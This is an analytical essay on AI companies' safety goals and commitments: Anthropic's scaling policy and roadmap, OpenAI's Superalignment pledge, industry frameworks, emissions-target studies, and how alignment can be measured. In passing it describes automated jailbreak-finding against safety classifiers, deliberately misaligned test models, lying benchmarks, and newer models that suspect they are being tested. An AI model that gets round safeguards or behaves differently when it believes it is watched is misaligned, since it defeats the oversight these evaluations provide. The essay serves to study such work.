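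Anthropic described the third safety level in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined and never completed the definitions. According to Anthropic (2026), the third level worked. To meet it, staff developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and the company put the whole set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. The contrast between the levels seems to support specific goals, but the third level was also closer to what the company could already do, so specificity may not explain its success.

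Anthropic sometimes changed its specific requirements. In October 2024, it acknowledged that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its policy's three-month limit. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the limit to six months. In May 2025, the month the third level took effect, it amended the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a foreign state had compromised. Anthropic called the change minor. A vague promise to "keep our models secure" would have needed no amendment, and outsiders might never have learned that the company's protections excluded these insiders.

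By early 2026 Anthropic had concluded that nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available before laboratory studies could be finished. The higher levels also seemed out of reach for one company. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

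Williams and Freund report that another of Anthropic's reasons was its incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals.

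### A forcing function

Anthropic calls the Roadmap's public goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It can change them, but it promises to try not to make them easier just because it can't meet them.

Anthropic hopes the goals will act as a "forcing function", something that makes people do what they might otherwise put off. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on December 2, explains that safety work might need one because it can require help and sacrifices from several departments, and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

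This resembles the earlier argument that a specific safety goal can stop a launch date from crowding out safety. If a security team needs another department's engineers for a week, it can point to a date the company's leaders published. The main penalty for missing the date is embarrassment. Anthropic must discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports, but its policy doesn't require it to delay a model because of them.

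Employees and the board see a fuller version of the Roadmap than the public does, so staff may be working towards more specific goals than the published ones.

### Eight goals after eight months

The table combines the Roadmap's log of updates with Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the original wording. As of late November, the log had no newer entries.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
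|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Complete, with two projects started |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Complete on March 29 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Complete, according to an entry of July 8 |
| Keep Claude's training and behaviour in line with its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
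| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than outside testers can | January 1, 2027 | Complete on October 6 |
| Investigate misuse with little or no human help | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of AI development and use AI to monitor them | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

### The goal that Anthropic finished early

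The clearest success was in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders bounties for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. Its goal was to develop an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding, because progress on this research problem might be hard to predict.

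Staff built an automated system and gave it eight questions that bounty hunters had also worked on. The system and the bounty hunters had to get past three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, so there were 24 comparisons, one for each question and generation. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete almost three months early.

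This is an impressive result, but a system could beat the best entry on each question without matching everything the bounty hunters found. If 100 people discovered 40 different weaknesses, and the system discovered one that worked better than any of them, it would win the contest and still miss those 40. Anthropic judged its own findings more substantial overall, which was the test it had set, but it announced the result before publishing a detailed comparison.

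A performance goal worked here even though the task involved research. Unlike the students in the phone company simulation, Anthropic's engineers already had "a technical path in mind" when the company set the goal.

### Goals to find things out

Anthropic's ambitious security projects, which it calls "moonshots", began with goals that were closer to learning goals. The first goal was only to choose projects and set timelines. Anthropic chose two. One was a prototype of an extremely secure research environment, to find out how much the security would slow people down. The other was a way of signing a model's answers to prove which model had produced them, so that the company could tell if an intruder had tampered with the model.

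For the first phase of the secure environment, staff had to list the necessary components and estimate costs and timelines by May 15. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30 so staff could work on more general security improvements. In October the company judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the list and built prototypes, but had not focused on the physical security in the original plan.

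Anthropic argued that the general improvements would do more for safety, and it may have been right. Flexible goals exist partly to allow such decisions. But the log would look much the same if staff had fallen behind and someone had then found a good reason to move the date. The episode also shows that safety goals compete for staff with one another and with product launches.

The signing project went more smoothly. Staff built a working prototype and began signing all of the company's internal model traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has also published research on the technique, listed on its *Frontier Red Team* page, so outsiders can examine some of the work.

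The data-retention goal was also to investigate a problem. Anthropic promises some customers that it will keep none of their data, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Staff finished a report on the problem three days early. The company then had six weeks to set a follow-up goal or announce that it wouldn't, and on May 5 it announced that it wouldn't. It had begun a major project on data retention and thought other internal processes would put enough pressure on staff. Anthropic evidently doesn't think all important safety work needs a public deadline.

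### The alignment goal

The goal that Anthropic retired, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", was the one most directly about alignment. The constitution sets out the character and principles the company wants its Claude models to have. Staff had to keep the public version current, check a sample of training data against it, and assess whether Claude behaved accordingly. They also had to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and test their methods thoroughly, probably on models they had deliberately misaligned.

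Anthropic did most of what it had planned. All its recent system cards, the documents that describe new models, include evidence from interpretability. The check of training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so staff stopped running it routinely. Staff also used deliberately misaligned models to test the company's arguments that Claude was aligned, but less extensively than intended.

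Anthropic had already changed the goal's wording once. The original goal gave it 90 days to update the public Constitution after a relevant internal change. From July, the 90 days began when the company deployed a model trained on the new version. If staff changed the document on January 1 and deployed the model on June 1, the deadline would move from the start of April to the end of August. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new definition is reasonable, but it makes the goal easier to meet.

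The company retired the goal to reflect on "which goals are most effective for alignment". It still plans to keep the Constitution current. But since October the Roadmap has had dated goals for security, misuse, monitoring and policy, and none specifically for alignment.

The old goal consisted mainly of activities, and staff could have completed all of them and still trained a misaligned model. Anthropic's longer-term aim was closer to a safety result. It wanted serious violations of the Constitution to be rare in real use, at least when Claude could detect them, unless someone had deliberately jailbroken the model. But Anthropic set no deadline for this aim and didn't put a number on "rare". Whether the company can write a better alignment goal will depend partly on how well anyone can measure alignment.

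### How difficult were the goals?

Anthropic was highly confident of reaching the first two goals, which were due within six weeks of being set. These goals were easy by Locke's standard, under which a goal is difficult only if at most a tenth of people can reach it.

One of the policy goals that Anthropic added in October is almost impossible to fail. By January 15, 2027, the company must either publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, and a few paragraphs would be enough. The promise to follow the data-retention report with either a new goal or an announcement that there wouldn't be one was similarly easy to keep.

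At the other extreme, the first aim in the Public Benefit Report by Anthropic (2026) is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". This is far more difficult than anything in the Roadmap, but its wording gives no date and no test for when the problems are solved. A company can easily write a specific goal or a difficult one, but it is harder to write one that is both. The red-teaming goal probably came closest.

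Even when a company meets a difficult goal, setting the goal may not have caused the result. Anthropic may have put projects on the Roadmap because they were already going well. There is no similar company without a Roadmap to compare it with, and comparing Anthropic with its own past would be misleading because it changed the rest of its policy at the same time. No developer is known to have run a randomized test, but one could list twenty planned safety projects, give public deadlines to ten chosen at random, and see whether those ten progressed faster.

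### The threshold came before the deadlines

Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by the time AI could dramatically speed up research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told the US financial regulator that, by its own definition, it had already reached that point. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Two of the goals it had hoped to meet by then, for investigating misuse and monitoring its own AI development, were not due until January 1.

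Anthropic had expected to meet only "most" of the goals and didn't think its newest released model had crossed the threshold, so this wasn't a broken promise. But it does show a weakness of calendar dates, which give staff a clear schedule even though a model may become dangerous before the date arrives. Under the old if-then commitments, the safeguards were due whenever a model became dangerous enough to need them, though staff couldn't know how long they had.

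On November 30, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause, and no goal on the Roadmap required it. Evidently, a company's leaders can make a major safety decision without a specific target that requires it. We can't tell from the pause whether they would do so reliably, or whether they would have acted sooner under the old policy.

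Anthropic has also begun work related to its new policy goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines possible laws on the pace of AI development and on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. His authorship suggests that the goals have support from the company's leadership.

### A plan or a promise?

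In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time and decides for itself whether its arguments for safety are strong enough, so others have to trust the company. Mowshowitz thinks the main purpose of the old safety levels was to make Anthropic keep its promises, even if this proved expensive, or admit that it hadn't.

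Mowshowitz also thinks the goals miss the main danger. The goals Anthropic attached to automated research deal with threats such as theft, misuse and untrustworthy insiders, but he is more worried that AI will improve itself rapidly and outsmart the people who built it. If he is right, Anthropic could meet every goal on time and still be unprepared for this danger.

Williams and Freund also reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They think the Roadmap's near-term goals make it easier for outsiders to assess the company's plans and progress. But they share some of Mowshowitz's concerns. They note that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming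 more open in return.

They suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its Roadmap goals. This would help meet one of goal-setting theory's conditions, that people have the resources to reach the goal, and would make it harder to move people to other work when a launch approaches.

Each side has some later evidence in its favour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits having wrongly doubted the Risk Reports, because Anthropic used them to disclose a lot of information it could have withheld, some of it alarming. But criticism of the dropped commitment has continued. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October exchange in which Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, included the dropped commitment in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

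The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from goals. Mowshowitz wants commitments that hold even when the company would prefer to break them. Goal-setting theory is about how goals help people who are already committed to them, and those goals don't have to be binding. Most people training for a marathon could quit without any penalty, but having a race date still helps them keep training. But a non-binding safety goal gives the public little protection if a company's leaders lose interest in it.

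### OpenAI's four-year pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made a much more ambitious pledge in its announcement *Introducing Superalignment*. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would try within four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. It would consider the problem solved when evidence and arguments had convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

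The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the share of computing power OpenAI had promised.

The pledge was difficult and had a date and a budget, but it met few of the theory's other conditions. Nobody knew how to solve the problem, and the team apparently lacked resources and had to compete with OpenAI's products for computing power. The pledge's failure is therefore weak evidence against specific, difficult goals in general, and better evidence that a company can announce such a goal without giving people what they need to reach it.

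The two parts of the pledge also failed in different ways. The team might have missed the research goal despite excellent work, because the problem may not be solvable in four years. But OpenAI controlled the computing power, so if Kahn's sources were right, the shortfall reflected the company's priorities.

Outsiders couldn't easily check the budget either, because OpenAI hadn't published how much computing power it had secured or a schedule for giving the team its share. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, the team might have expected 20,000 from the first day, while a manager could have given it 2,000 in the first year and said the rest would come later. Both could have thought they were interpreting "twenty percent" correctly, even though the figure sounds exact.

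### Thresholds with numbers

Most developers' frameworks contain thresholds rather than goals with deadlines, and some of the thresholds have numbers. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 sets two unusually clear thresholds that a model must meet before release. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they appear to believe.

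Both thresholds are specific, but the second is easy to meet. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. Engineers who treated the threshold as their target could stop once they met it, like those in the earlier example who stopped at 8 weaknesses.

Developers also differ in how precisely they define the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

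| Developer | When AI has sped up AI research enough to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without major help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the difference |
| OpenAI, for its higher "Critical" level | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months |
| Google DeepMind | The use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past |

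Anthropic and OpenAI also count AI that could do the research itself, even if progress has not yet sped up. Google DeepMind's wording is the most open to interpretation, because people can disagree about what "substantially" means.

Anthropic's number needs some explanation too. Progress in AI multiplies from year to year, so twice the rate doesn't mean twice the gain. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a total improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. In general, if a normal year improves AI by a factor of g and progress becomes k times as fast, then

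improvement in one year = gᵏ

and Anthropic's threshold is k = 2.

In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that k was below 2. The evaluation organisation METR had access to the private version of the company's risk report, and Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of an 81-fold one, a difference that would be hard to measure reliably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

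They could disagree despite having an exact number because k depends on how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from automation, since hiring more researchers or buying more chips could have sped up progress too.

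## Are precise public commitments kept more often than vague ones?

Nobody has shown that companies keep precise public commitments more often than vague ones. In the most detailed study of AI companies' promises, some of the most definite promises scored lowest, although the scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Far more companies have set numerical targets for cutting carbon emissions. About three in five of those with targets due in 2020 met them, but nearly a third stopped mentioning theirs without reporting a result. The better argument for precise commitments is that outsiders can tell whether a company has kept them.

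### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. The commitments did not specify what would count as fulfilling them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its published documents showed it had done what it promised.

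The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The table gives the average for each commitment, with an example of what the companies promised. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

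| Commitment | Average score | Example of what companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Build tools that identify the company's own output |
| Public reporting | 64% | Report a model's capabilities and limitations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Advance privacy and protect children |
| Information sharing | 53% | Join a forum that develops safety standards |
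| Red-teaming | 35% | Test for listed dangers, such as models that copy themselves |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Support research on problems such as climate change |
| Reports from outsiders | 34% | Offer bounties or prizes for finding weaknesses |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Detect insider threats and limit staff access |

Wang and colleagues also give 23 percent for the security of model weights. The two figures differ because Palantir has full marks in their table but zero in their text. The lower figure fits their statement that no company got full marks.

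### The definite promises did no better

Wang and colleagues cite the commitment on risks to society as the clearest example of vague wording, yet it had the third-highest score. In their table, 12 of the 16 companies earned the point for advancing safety research, 11 for protecting children and 10 for advancing privacy. A programme to detect insider threats is much more specific, but the researchers found evidence of one only at Anthropic. Four companies had set up bounties or prizes for outsiders who find weaknesses.

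There were exceptions in both directions. Only two companies showed that they "empower" their trust and safety teams, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although both promises are vague. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is a fairly definite task and also helps to sell the models. Cost and commercial advantage seem to explain the scores better than wording does, but this inference rests on only eight commitments, and nobody has rated their precision.

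The top score is also inflated, because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so automatically earned the points for marking such content. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

### Why this isn't a clean test

The scores measure what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Security teams have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences. Anthropic lost the point for limiting access to model weights because it described access controls in its policy without saying that they covered the weights, though it may have restricted access all along.

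Vague promises are also easier to satisfy. Suppose one landlord promises to take fire safety seriously, and another promises to test the alarms every month. The first tests them twice in a year and can reasonably claim to have kept the promise. The second tests them ten times and has broken the promise twice. The first landlord would do better in a study of kept promises, even though the second landlord's tenants are safer.

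Where a commitment was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The commitment on red-teaming was more definite and listed specific dangers. Amazon earned a point for red-teaming its own models but lost another because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for all of those dangers.

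Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed in 76 percent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. They attribute many of their disagreements to ambiguous commitments and uneven documentation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Precision can't explain that gap, because all 16 signed essentially the same text. It could explain differences between commitments, but the commitments also differ in subject, cost and secrecy.

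A cleaner test would give companies either a vague or a precise version of the same promise. A government could choose eight companies at random and ask them to "reward outsiders who find weaknesses", then ask another eight to open a bounty programme by June 1 that pays at least $10,000 for each serious weakness. A year later, researchers could compare how much each group had paid out. That would show whether precision changed what companies did, which is more useful than knowing which promise was easier to keep.

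### Precision for the sake of checking

Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend that commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. They also suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

Locke and Latham value specificity for its effect on the people who pursue a goal. Wang and colleagues want it so that the public and the company interpret a promise the same way. A private goal could motivate a safety team, and outsiders could easily check a public promise even if it motivated nobody.

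The two reasons can reinforce each other. If managers expect outsiders to notice a broken promise, they may give staff the time and computing power to keep it. This depends on someone checking and on the company having something to lose.

### A promise with a deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed further commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks AI companies' promises, reported that month that most of the original signatories had not fully met the commitment.

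More of the companies published a framework after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published documents, includes frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Of the other eight, six had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still asking two of the companies missing from the list, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish full frameworks.

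Other parts of the Seoul commitments were much less exact. Companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025), but each company could decide what was intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all 12 published frameworks scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

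The Seoul commitments allow a small comparison of precise and vague promises within one document. Twelve of 20 companies kept the precise promise to publish a framework, though some were late, and none did well on the vaguer promise about risk. This is only weak evidence that precision helps, because publishing a document is also much easier than deciding how many deaths a company should be willing to risk.

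The frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. These scores can't show whether companies keep precise commitments more often than vague ones, because the researchers gave lower marks to phrases such as "may consider" than to firm commitments. A high score therefore partly reflects how precise a framework is, not whether the company has kept to it.

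### Promises that change

A company can avoid breaking a precise promise by rewriting it. A draft of xAI's framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The version released in August 2025 left them out, though it did set numbers for refusals and lying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. We can't tell whether xAI dropped the thresholds for that reason. As with Anthropic's amended security standard, outsiders could spot the change only because the earlier wording was exact.

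The Seoul signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

Vaguer statements have partly replaced them. By that July, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each said they supported having the option to pause, but only if rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time. According to the institute, the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without those definitions, a company would find it hard to break such a promise.

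Laws can unintentionally encourage this vagueness. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that writes "we will test every model for these six dangers" takes on more legal risk than one that writes "we will test as appropriate". Unless the law also requires a minimum level of detail, the framework with the least legal risk may be the least useful to people outside the company.

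### What happened to 1,041 emissions targets

Corporate carbon targets are the closest comparison with a large sample. As with AI safety, companies choose their own targets and bear the costs, while most of the benefits go to other people. Emissions are easier to check, however, because everyone can count them in tonnes.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, which collects environmental data from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of the relevant emissions.

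| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

The third group makes the failure rate look lower than it probably was. Some of these companies had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones for later years, while others seem to have quietly dropped targets they expected to miss. Finnair did both, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Its financial statements for 2020 didn't mention its target for that year, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

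For companies in this group that had promised to cut their total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from other data. They found that 63 percent would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320 companies, then

share that missed = (88 + 0.63 × 320) / 1,041 ≈ 28%

which is more than three times the reported share. This is only a rough estimate, since companies with other kinds of targets may have done better or worse.

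Few people noticed the failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of the 78 acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had already acknowledged. On average, companies that missed targets saw no significant fall in their share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies announced the targets.

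Companies that admitted missing their targets may have fared worse than those that stayed silent. After news articles about missed targets at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 6 percent more than expected and FedEx's about 4 percent more. Both companies later faced shareholder proposals about the environment. Two cases are weak evidence, but a safety team that wants its company to admit missed targets could face the same problem if rivals stop mentioning theirs.

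All these targets had numbers and dates, so the study can't show that companies keep precise promises more often than vague ones. It also relies mainly on companies' own reports. The pandemic may have affected some results, and companies with 2020 targets already tended to have better environmental records than other companies that reported to CDP.

### Do harder targets produce better results?

Harder emissions targets don't seem to fail more often than easier ones. Jiang and colleagues found no link between ambition and failure. *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016), an earlier study of CDP data, found that companies with more difficult targets got further towards them, measured as the percentage of the target completed. A company that aims to cut emissions by 20 percent and manages 15 has completed 75 percent of its target.

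That fits goal-setting theory. The link was also stronger for projects that required more novel knowledge. This is encouraging for safety research, but surprising, because demanding goals could hurt the performance of people who were still learning to direct air traffic. The results may differ because a company has years to find a method and can hire people who know one. Financial rewards weakened the link, so paying managers to meet a hard target may help less than expected.

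But companies may set difficult targets because they already expect to meet them. If an electricity company plans to close its largest coal plant, it can promise a 40 percent cut in emissions with little risk. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) make this objection to earlier research in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*. They add that meeting a target is a poor measure of success when some companies choose targets they can meet within a year.

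Sun and colleagues then tested goal-setting theory more directly. They studied over 700 companies, some of which had adopted "science-based" targets, which an outside body checks for ambition. They compared the change in emissions at companies that adopted a target with the change at similar companies that didn't. If the first group cut emissions by 10 percent and the second by 8 percent, for example, they would attribute only 2 percentage points of the cut to the target.

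They found no clear overall effect. A small number of early adopters improved after four or five years, and in some analyses the companies already among the cleanest cut their emissions faster. The dirtiest companies didn't improve. The result is disappointing for the theory because the targets met several of its conditions. They were specific, difficult and public, and annual progress reports provided feedback. But most companies had adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, so the benefits may not have had time to appear.

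Distant targets have similarly modest results. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, report that by 2024, 1,236 of 1,972 large companies had promised to reach net zero emissions around mid-century, up from 70 in 2019. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts after these promises, though their estimates were imprecise and consistent with gradual reductions. Companies improved some of their more demanding management practices, but the improvements often began before the announcement, so the targets may not have caused them, as with Anthropic's Roadmap.

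Some evidence favours more demanding targets. In 2019, Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer found that having a climate target made no overall difference to emissions, but that more ambitious and longer-term targets were associated with larger cuts. Here too, companies may have chosen targets that suited their plans. Aldy, Toffel and Ong also show that companies' voluntary targets often mirror official ones, so a company might meet its target because of a government policy such as a carbon tax, rather than because of its commitment.

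Outside attention may matter more than the numbers in a target. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more media coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and were less likely to stop reporting on them. The researchers recommend that companies announce results on fixed dates, as they do for earnings, and that organisations track the outcome of each target. METR's list already tracks the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Anyone making a similar list for the White House promise to protect children would first have to decide what counts as keeping it.

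## Can progress on alignment be measured well enough to guide a goal?

Researchers can measure some alignment failures, such as a model's tendency to lie under pressure, well enough to set targets for reducing them. They can't yet measure whether a model is aligned overall. Existing measures are also becoming less reliable, because the newest models often suspect they are being tested.

Goal-setting theory lists feedback among its conditions, and participants in the experiments could usually trust their feedback. A student in the phone company simulation who read that she had 6 percent of the market did have 6 percent. Safety staff can get feedback that is precise but wrong. That could harm a team with a specific goal more than one with a vague goal, since people committed to a number follow it more closely. This is an inference, and how much it matters depends on the kind of safety work.

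| Safety work | Source of feedback | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model from theft | Inspectors check each control | Whether there is a weak point that nobody listed |
| Resisting known kinds of misuse | Testers attack the safeguards | Whether attackers will find a new method |
| Alignment | Testers watch how the model behaves | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests |

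### Locks and attacks

Feedback is clearest in security. If a company decides that only 20 people may copy a model's weights, an inspector can count the people who have access. The inspector gets the answer the same day, and the model can't influence it.

Combining the answers into one measure of progress is harder. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements, but also writes that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". A team that has finished 95 of 100 improvements scores well by count, but an intruder may need only one of the five weaknesses that remain. The count is therefore better feedback on the team's work than on whether the model is safe from theft.

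A measurable target also helps a team only if someone checks it. Anyone can in principle verify whether a classifier is running, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own document, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The gap affected the company's rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

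Misuse is harder to measure, but testers can clearly see when they have persuaded a model to give dangerous instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A safeguards team could easily use this measure as a goal. But AISI's testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and Anthropic says it can't promise a specific level of protection in the future, because attackers adapt.

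### Ten failures with a score

Some alignment problems also have usable scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. They had AI agents try to reduce each problem in small, openly available models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on several benchmarks (standard tests) and tried again, for up to 48 hours per run.

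For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Suppose a model resists 60 percent of attacks before training and 90 percent afterwards. It has closed (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 75 percent of the gap to full resistance. The researchers multiplied these shares together, as in the stricter of the two AGI scores, so that an agent couldn't score well overall by fixing one version of a problem and ignoring the rest.

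The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on larger models. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over. A safety team that wants a measurable target for honesty should probably use several different tests.

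Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for, taking about six hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

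This result may reflect the feedback each side received as much as the relative abilities of people and machines. The agents saw a score after every attempt, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't see its score and revise it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that the best of 150 noisy scores will overstate how good the method is. A fairer comparison would let the human researchers see their results and try again.

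Sharing results also seemed to help the agents in the study. When the researchers stopped them from reading one another's results, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. That was a single run, and goal-setting theory is about people, so it is only a hint that a human team would benefit from sharing results too.

### What the ten failures leave out

Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had benchmarks. They acknowledge that if a failure is new or very rare, there may be no test for it and so nothing for an agent to improve. Human teams have the same problem, since they can't aim to halve the rate of a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

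Rarity is a problem even when people know what to look for. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its conversations and testers run n similar conversations, then

chance of seeing no misbehaviour = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. Yet a million user conversations would produce about 100. Testers would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

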